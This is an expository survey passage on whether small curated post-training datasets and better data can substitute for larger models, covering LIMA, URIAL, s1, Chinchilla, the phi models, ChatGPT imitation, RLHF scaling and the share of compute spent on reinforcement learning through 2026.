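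Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, automated the selection by having ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5 and keeping the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. On 160 prompts, a majority vote of three people favored the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data 63 times and the one trained on all the data 33 times, with 64 ties. A model trained on about 9,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than one trained on the filtered set, so the gain did not come from using less data.

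Two of their other results fit the hypothesis less well. Models trained on 9,000 filtered examples did better than those trained on 3,000 or 6,000, so more good data still helped beyond a thousand examples. On MMLU, models trained on the full data set scored higher than those trained on the filtered one, with 40.9 versus 38.8 percent at 7 billion parameters and 47.9 versus 46.1 percent at 13 billion. The discarded examples apparently helped with something that people reading the answers did not notice.

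Selecting examples by length is cruder than using ChatGPT's ratings but may work even better. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard data sets. The resulting models beat those trained on LIMA's or AlpaGasus's selections, as judged by the language models GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Long answers contain more text to learn from, but judges also tend to favor length, so part of the improvement may reflect that preference.

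### Three examples and no training

If tuning teaches only a format, a prompt should do the same job. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a method called URIAL. They put a 671-word prompt before each request, containing a description of a helpful, honest assistant and three sample questions with answers. The sample answers had the style that people like in ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. Askell and colleagues had used a similar 4,600-word prompt in 2021.

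GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. With URIAL, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat version and 3.33 for the same base model with a plain template. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model averaged 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after its developer's supervised fine-tuning. For the weaker 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Meta's chat version averaged 4.47, higher than the base model's 4.33 with URIAL.

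Lin and colleagues also examined how tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a tuned Llama 2 write an answer, then checked at each token what the base model would have chosen after the same text. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as an answer went on.

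This is good evidence that much of what tuning changes is style. But the comparison counts every token equally, even though a single token can decide whether an answer is right. The base model also had help, because at each step it received everything the tuned model had written so far. Lin and colleagues wrote that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act in software.

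### What a preference test could miss

LIMA's evaluation recorded which answer people preferred. It could not show whether the answers were correct, beyond what a crowdworker happened to notice, or whether more training would have made the model better at hard problems.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* how misleading preference tests can be. They tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand worked solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7 percent of the test questions correctly, and the GSM8K copy 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the instructions from the LIMA experiment, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24 percent. Human judges might have checked the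 arithmetic. Preference tests do not always fail this way, since GPT-4o favored the more accurate copy on questions that require combining two facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the amount of data from zero to as many as 10,000 examples per task, for mathematics, coding, following instructions and combining facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Such a curve has to flatten before it reaches 100 percent, but it had not done so within their data.

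To see what the extra examples taught, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes were mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which has an interest in the finding that more data helps. The mathematics results did hold up on a private set of similar problems, which makes it unlikely that the model had simply seen the test questions.

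They also showed that tuning can add knowledge. They trained models on 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining data ended, then asked questions that required a further step, such as who the father of the year's most streamed artist is. After this training, the base model answered 37 percent correctly, while a model that had first practiced two-step questions without any new facts answered 55 percent correctly. A hundred facts is a tiny addition, though, so the result is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining.

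### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from deeper knowledge inside the model. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W h

The researchers kept all the layers of a Llama 2 base model fixed and trained only a change to its output matrix W, bringing the model's token probabilities as close as possible to those of Meta's chat version. This let the model choose different words without changing how it processed the text. They called what the model gained "superficial knowledge".

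| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7 billion | GSM8K, 13 billion | TruthfulQA, 7 billion | TruthfulQA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| With URIAL's prompt | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| New final matrix only | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Meta's chat version | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

The figures are percentages of answers that were correct, or for TruthfulQA both true and informative. A new final matrix recovered more than half of the chat version's gain in mathematics and eliminated harmful and toxic answers on the researchers' tests. Tuning on LIMA's examples made the smaller model less safe, raising its harm score from 3.84 to 4.63 on a scale where the chat version scored 1.00, so LIMA's thirteen examples of refusing were too few.

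The new matrix could supply the chat version's style but not its arithmetic, as one problem shows. A customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The model with the new matrix set out the calculation neatly but gave the total as $894, while the chat version gave the correct total, $694. The totals differ by only one digit, so the error would barely affect Lin and colleagues' count of changed tokens.

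### Small data sets for reasoning

By 2025, the dispute had moved to models that reason at length before answering, where the hypothesis seemed least likely to hold. *LIMO* (2025) argues that it does hold, reporting 57.1 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, and 94.8 percent on the MATH benchmark with 817 training examples. The paper attributes these results to the mathematics that models already learn in pretraining, which a few hundred detailed solutions can bring out.

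Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, reached a similar result with 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and solution for each. They removed faulty examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled from 50 subjects, favoring questions with long solutions. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also used budget forcing, in which a program replaced the model's attempt to stop reasoning with the word "Wait", and the model often went on to find its own mistake.

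Their paper includes results for other models of the same size that were also trained on a stronger model's solutions. The scores in the table are all without budget forcing, which raised s1's AIME score to 56.7.

| Model | Examples | Teacher | Teacher's AIME score | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, before this training | – | – | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
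| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ | 50.0 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over their thousand. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the model trained on the larger set scored 53.3 percent by answering just one more correctly than s1. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit. Training on more of Gemini's solutions also had limited room to help, because s1 with budget forcing already scored within four points of Gemini.

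The teacher model seems to matter at least as much as the number of examples. Sky-T1 and Bespoke were both trained on 17,000 examples, but Bespoke had a much stronger teacher and scored 20 points higher on AIME. The s1 team later made a better version, s1.1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the change as replacing Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's.

Another 2025 project, OpenThoughts, kept improving its models as its data grew to about a million examples. This need not conflict with s1's results. In the table, AIME scores rise by 23 points with the first thousand examples and by another 23 with R1-distill's 800,000. On the easier MATH500, the corresponding gains are 8.6 and 1.7 points. A thousand examples can therefore provide most of the possible gain on problems a model nearly solves already, while harder problems can benefit from much more data. The table can't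 firmly establish this, because R1-distill also had a better teacher.

Two details of the s1 experiment affect what it implies about the hypothesis. LIMA started from a base model, but s1 started from a Qwen model that its developer had already post-trained, so s1's thousand examples came on top of a large and unknown number of others. On the other hand, an automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of s1's training solutions to be correct. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from solutions that are wrong nearly half the time, but it can learn from them to work at length and check its steps. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise supposed that the model could already reason and that their training activated this ability.

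### The shortest program that does the job

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "capabilities". If a base model solves 4 percent of school mathematics problems and a tuned one solves 46 percent, one can say either that tuning taught the model mathematics or that it brought out mathematics the model already knew. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced the word with a quantity that can be estimated, the length of a computer program.

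Take the task of solving school mathematics problems such as "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", with a target of 90 percent correct. A program that did this from scratch would have to handle English, plan the steps and calculate, so even the shortest one would presumably be very long. Now suppose the program may use a pretrained model without counting the model's own size. It might need only a few lines that put a good prompt in front of each problem. In general, for a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, the complexity is

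C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that are complex without a model, this length is small for a high δ.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds. The first contains a prompt, the second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering, and the third contains added parameters. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length, and the model is used to compress the text. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens averaged 2 bits each, its data set would take up about 190 kilobytes.

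The measured programs were often even smaller. The three pretrained models in the study, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at first solved 2.6 to 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. For translation from English to French, about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

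Reaching a pretrained model's best score could take a far larger program. The smallest model's performance on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. That figure may be much too high, because the study's largest training set takes up less than 4 megabytes, and a program could in principle contain the data and repeat the training.

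After the developers' own post-training, the models came close to their best scores with programs of about a kilobyte. Post-training also raised the best GSM8K score the researchers could reach with the smallest model from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. As far as the researchers' programs could show, post-training did more than make existing performance easier to reach. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which may explain part of both effects.

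By this measure, LIMA and URIAL are two ways of finding short programs, and both support the hypothesis. Prompts like URIAL's gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small sets of examples at medium lengths, and added parameters at the longest. Raghavendra and colleagues' rising scores are also compatible with the hypothesis, because a higher target can require a longer program. Retraining the final matrix took a long program and led to low accuracy, so that experiment is a poor test of how little information a model needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also saw no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single layer can express.

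The new definition is also incomplete, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose not to specify how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires. The adaptation can count as superficial if the target is 72 percent on school mathematics but not if it is 95 percent, so people can disagree about the label while accepting the same measurements.

Program length also does not measure the work of finding the program. The s1 team generated 59,000 solutions and tested two models on the questions before choosing a thousand examples. Training on a random thousand from the same pool gave an AIME score 13 points lower. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the main limitation of their approach was the mental effort of constructing the examples, which was hard to scale up.

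## 2021 to 2026: whether better data can replace a larger model

LIMA and s1 each needed only a thousand examples, but they started from models with 65 and 32 billion parameters, so neither replaced a large model with good data. The claim that data can do this has three versions, which researchers have tested separately, with different results. The first is that labeled examples (inputs paired with the right output) can make up for missing parameters. The second is that a small model trained on more text beats a larger model trained on less. The third is that a model learns more from good text than from a larger amount of ordinary text.

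### Labeled examples instead of parameters

Five months before the InstructGPT paper, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) compared the benefits of adding training examples and adding parameters in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*. For each of 12 tasks, they fine-tuned four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. On most tasks, more parameters and more examples both helped, and the 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as the 3-billion-parameter one when it had four times as many examples.

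They also compared the 800-million-parameter model with published scores for GPT-3, which is more than 200 times as large.

| Model | Examples | BoolQ | SQuADv2 | DROP | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 800 million | 32 | 65.0 | 39.4 | 23.8 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| T5, 800 million | 128 | 77.0 | 55.3 | 26.5 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| T5, 800 million | 512 | 82.5 | 70.5 | 31.2 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
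| T5, 800 million | 2,048 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 37.7 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Up to 64, in the prompt | 77.5 | 69.8 | 36.5 | 29.9 | 71.2 |

BoolQ, SQuADv2 and DROP supply a passage that contains the answer. On BoolQ and SQuADv2, 512 examples were enough to overtake GPT-3. One person writing a question a minute could produce that many in about nine hours. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, supply only the question. On these, 64 times as many examples made almost no difference.

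To check whether the format was responsible, Kirstain and colleagues gave the models questions from Natural Questions in different forms. Going from 32 to 2,048 examples raised the smallest model's score from 14.5 to 52.5 when the prompt listed possible answers, but only from 1.0 to 4.0 when it contained just the question. They explain that a model can learn a strategy from examples but not a fact that the examples don't contain. If the question is the capital of Micronesia and the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, a model can rule out Rome and Tokyo and guess between the other two. Without options, it can answer correctly only if the name Palikir appeared in its training data.

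The comparison with GPT-3 has the same weakness as the InstructGPT one, because it sets a tuned small model against an untuned large one. Each T5 model had also learned only one task. The comparisons between T5 models are fairer, and in those, larger models did better on every task.

### More text instead of parameters

Pretraining text can supply the facts that a few hundred labeled examples cannot. In the same month as the InstructGPT paper, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between parameters and text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

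C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, so doubling the size at a fixed cost halves the text. They trained more than 400 models and, in one of three analyses, fitted their losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term shrinks as the model grows and the last one shrinks as it reads more. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest where

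αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, a slightly larger model would gain as much from its size as it would lose from training on less text. Solving for N shows that the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The estimated exponent is between 0.46 and 0.50 in all three analyses, compared with 0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' work. With ten times as much compute, a developer should therefore make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text.

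The two results differ partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of the run's length. A model stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one trained on the same amount of text with a schedule that ends when training does. Measuring loss partway through therefore made training on less text look less effective than it was.

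Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as an earlier model, Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Natural Questions | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA | 57.2 | 64.6 |

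Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and on trivia, where Kirstain and colleagues had found that only more parameters helped. The comparison includes only two training runs at this scale, but the differences are large and nearly all favor Chinchilla.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb, while GPT-3 was trained on 1.7. By that rule, OpenAI would have done better to use GPT-3's computing to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. This also makes the InstructGPT result look less impressive. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest GPT-3, or about 230 per parameter, so OpenAI's labelers were comparing a thoroughly trained small model with a large one trained on far too few tokens for its size.

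Chinchilla took as much compute to train as Gopher, so training on more text had allowed a smaller model but had not reduced the compute needed for training. At a quarter of Gopher's size, Chinchilla did take less compute to run and fine-tune. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than that, which makes training less efficient but produces a model that needs little compute to use.

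### Better text instead of more text

Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the text was good. A year later, in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) tried to show that a model trained on good text could do without a large dataset. They trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs, for roughly eight passes over about 7 billion tokens.

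Most of the training data was public code. The researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 files for their value to a student of basic programming, then trained a simple classifier to apply the same standard to the rest. They added just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. To vary the textbooks, they specified a topic and an audience for each.

The clearest evidence for filtering comes from a smaller model with 350 million parameters. Its score on HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, levelled off at 12.2 percent after about 200 billion tokens of training on unfiltered code. Training on filtered code instead raised the score to 17.7 percent in less than 40 percent of the steps, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1 percent.

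The researchers then fine-tuned phi-1 on about 880,000 exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. This raised its HumanEval score from 29 to 50.6 percent, its best-known result. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6 percent, or about 41 percent with a better prompt.

### Good data or familiar questions

Each exercise describes a Python function for the model to complete. HumanEval uses the same format, so some of the gain may have come from overlap between the exercises and the test. Gunasekar and colleagues found no copied problems, so they looked for exercises that resembled HumanEval problems. At their strictest setting, they removed about 40 percent of the exercises and retrained phi-1. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems each model solved.

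| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained | StarCoder, better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 that resembled an exercise | 59.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 |
| 48 that did not | 29.2 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| All 164 | 50.6 | 45.1 | 41.5 |

Phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from problems that resembled its exercises. On the other 48, where one problem is worth two percentage points, the models were about level. With looser settings, which removed fewer exercises, the retrained model led by three or four points on the unfamiliar problems. Gunasekar and colleagues still took the bottom row as proof that contamination did not explain the result. They also had colleagues write 50 unusual problems and had GPT-4 grade the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51.

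Matching a model 12 times larger is still a strong result. But it suggests that the exercises were "high quality" in large part because they resembled the test, as OpenAI's customer prompts had resembled the test that InstructGPT won.

Later phi models also came under suspicion. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People found them about as hard as the originals, but nearly every phi model did worse on them. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6 percent, though it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 could therefore do this kind of arithmetic, but not as well as its GSM8K score suggested.

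Filtering also worked without synthetic exercises. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) includes a model trained only on filtered web pages. It did better than an existing model of similar size, although its training set was 15 percent as large.

Microsoft's best answer to the charge of contamination came with the 14-billion-parameter phi-4. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) tested it on American high school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting its training data. Its average score was higher than those of much larger models, including some companies' flagship models.

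By then, however, the recipe was no longer small in scale, and better text had not removed the need for more text. Phi-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, some 200 times as many as phi-1, even counting phi-1's repeats. By the 6ND formula, training Phi-4 took over 40 percent more computing than training Chinchilla.

Phi-4 also scored poorly on factual recall, as Kirstain and colleagues would have predicted. It outscored GPT-4o, which had generated much of its training text, on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it got 3.0 percent right, compared with 39.4 percent for GPT-4o. A model can score low on SimpleQA by declining to answer, but a comparison of base models also suggests a weakness in recall. Phi-4's base model scored about 9 points higher in mathematics than the phi-3 base model of the same size, but slightly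 lower on trivia.

### Copies of ChatGPT

Phi-1 learned from a larger model's text in one narrow field. In early 2023, many developers were more ambitious and fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of questions. Some announced that their models nearly matched ChatGPT.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such copies to find out what the copies had learned. They trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

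On tests of knowledge, coding and general academic ability, however, more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes lowered the score. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of requests | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

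ChatGPT itself scored 31. The copies had learned to imitate its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copies did so 13 percent of the time at first and 81 percent after more training. The share of their answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge were unlikely to notice.

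Increasing the base model's size, in contrast, steadily raised both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models, whether through size or better pretraining data. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and data, because the smallest model, GPT-2, was also four years old and had been trained on much less text than LLaMA.

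This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning data can replace a larger model, but the bottom row of the table is a partial exception. After fine-tuning on six thousand examples of the right kind, the 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the untuned 13-billion-parameter one. A small amount of data could teach a narrow skill, and the mistake was to treat a convincing style as evidence that the model had gained all the other skills.

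### What RLHF adds at different sizes

Imitation takes the fewest resources of any form of post-training, and reinforcement learning might have achieved more. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) varied each part of the RLHF recipe in turn, using policy models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, science and programming.

With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, RLHF improved the smallest policy's average score by 4.4 percent and the largest policy's by 1.9 percent. Post-training data therefore slightly narrowed the gap between small and large models. The larger policy may have had fewer mistakes that this training could fix. Hou and colleagues suspected that errors in the reward model limited the larger policy's improvement, but the pattern also held with a larger reward model.

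Using a larger reward model and sampling more answers per prompt also brought small gains. The 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before PPO. PPO with four answers per prompt and a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 52.3. A 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.5, and going from four answers to 16 added only 0.1. On a test of general conversation, the smaller reward model worked better.

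Adding prompts for the policy helped least. Hou and colleagues had collected more than 200,000, but test scores soon levelled off while the reward kept rising throughout training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent noticeably lowered performance, which suggests that good prompts were scarce. Adding data for the reward model helped more, especially if it covered more questions instead of more solutions to the same ones.

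A month later, DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning could go much further with answers that a program can check. These experiments had used learned reward models, and their results made it reasonable in late 2024 to expect that reinforcement learning would remain a small final adjustment.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 also made imitation look much more effective. In Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 paper, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 800,000 of R1's examples scored within about seven points of R1 on the AIME mathematics competition. AIME problems have right answers, so an authoritative tone could not have raised the model's score. The result is still compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' findings, because the models trained on R1's examples started from a much stronger base model than LLaMA and copied worked reasoning, which is mainly useful for this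 kind of problem. This was closer to the narrow imitation that had worked in 2023.

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, according to Lambert. The student has 32 billion and uses all of them, so it needs about a twentieth of the memory but nearly as much computing per token.

The student models distilled from R1 also needed R1 to exist, just as phi-1 depended on GPT-3.5 to write its textbooks and GPT-4 to choose its code. In each case, somebody had first trained a large model, and a smaller one learned part of what it knew through the data. The smaller model is cheaper to run, but these results don't show that the field could have done without the large one.

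The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small, a more recent model, scored 40 on a general index, against 41 for Inkling, which has more than three times as many parameters. Inkling Small did slightly better on hard science questions but worse on factual knowledge, a familiar weakness of small models.

### Where the computing went

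InstructGPT's PPO run took less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining, so post-training looked like a way to improve a model with far less computing than scaling it up would take. Lambert collected figures for three later models from their developers' announcements in December 2026.

| Model | Pretraining, in GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining |
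|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5 percent |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170 percent |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 400 percent |

Beam comes from Reflection, a startup backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, and Inkling 2 Small comes from Thinking Machines. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, whether or not it is busy. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which uses a processor less fully than pretraining does, so its share of the arithmetic is lower than its share of GPU-hours. InstructGPT's 2 percent is a share of arithmetic and is not directly comparable with shares of GPU-hours.

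This is unlikely to account for the whole change. Even if Beam's processors did only a third as much arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning as during pretraining, the share would still be about 57 percent.

The last row is less reliable because Thinking Machines gave the length of pretraining but not the number of processors, which Lambert estimated. The ratio is high mainly because pretraining was short. The model used about three times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-R1 for reinforcement learning, but about a twenty-fourth as many for pretraining.

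Whole companies show the same shift. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining falls from 67 to 7 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training rises from 5 to 55 percent. The figures for the latest quarters are projections.

The expense comes partly from the length of the tasks. An InstructGPT episode was a single answer of at most about a thousand tokens. In Microsoft's figures for one day of training in 2026, which Lambert also cites, software engineering tasks took a median of 93 minutes and 249 turns. Beam's training included more than 100 million attempts at tasks, about 400 times as many as InstructGPT's. For work on this scale, Reflection agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for chips and other hardware, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute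 from SpaceX* (2026).

### What the data now consists of

Each example in InstructGPT's training data was a prompt with a person's answer or ranking. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that reinforcement learning now uses tasks, which have four parts: a world, such as a software project frozen at a certain moment; tools for acting in it; an intent, which is what somebody wanted done; and a grader that decides whether the model did it. The model must be able to fail and restart from exactly the same point.

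Pretraining could draw on an enormous amount of free text that people had put online over decades for their own reasons. Hall argues that there is no comparable supply of usable tasks. Software comes closest, since programmers keep old versions of their projects, written requests for changes, and automatic tests.

Few of the candidate tasks for SWE-bench, a test of whether a model can fix real software, survived quality checks. SWE-bench started with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 Python projects. Only about one in eight had been accepted, addressed a written request and included a test. Most of those no longer ran, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI then paid 93 programmers to check 1,699 of them, and they flagged more than two thirds as unfair, unclear or otherwise broken. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found faults in about a sixth of those.

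Lambert puts the number of environments in large training runs at about a million. SWE-bench originally turned about one in 39 proposed code changes into a task, before anyone checked the tasks for quality. At that rate, a million environments would require about 39 million proposed changes. Hall calls the work manufacturing more than curation, and developers have begun to automate it. Raschka reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling in a mixture of synthetic and human-made environments, after fine-tuning it on answers from other companies' open models.

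Training on graded tasks partly supports both sides of the argument over data quality and scale. Quality matters more than it did for web text, because a faulty grader rewards wrong answers every time the model tries the task, and a developer cannot get a thousand sound tasks by adding processors. But scale also matters, because the successful recipes use enormous numbers of good tasks and have the model attempt them millions of times.

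In 2022, OpenAI could count its spending on data separately from its spending on computing. That is harder in a run like Beam's, where people or programs supply the tasks and graders but the model writes nearly all the text it learns from, so much of the computing bill is the cost of making data. Measuring how much task quality contributes would require training the same model twice with the same number of GPU-hours, once on carefully checked tasks and once on tasks that weren't carefully checked. Lambert's figures compare different models with different tasks, so they show how the money was spent but not which spending led to the improvement.
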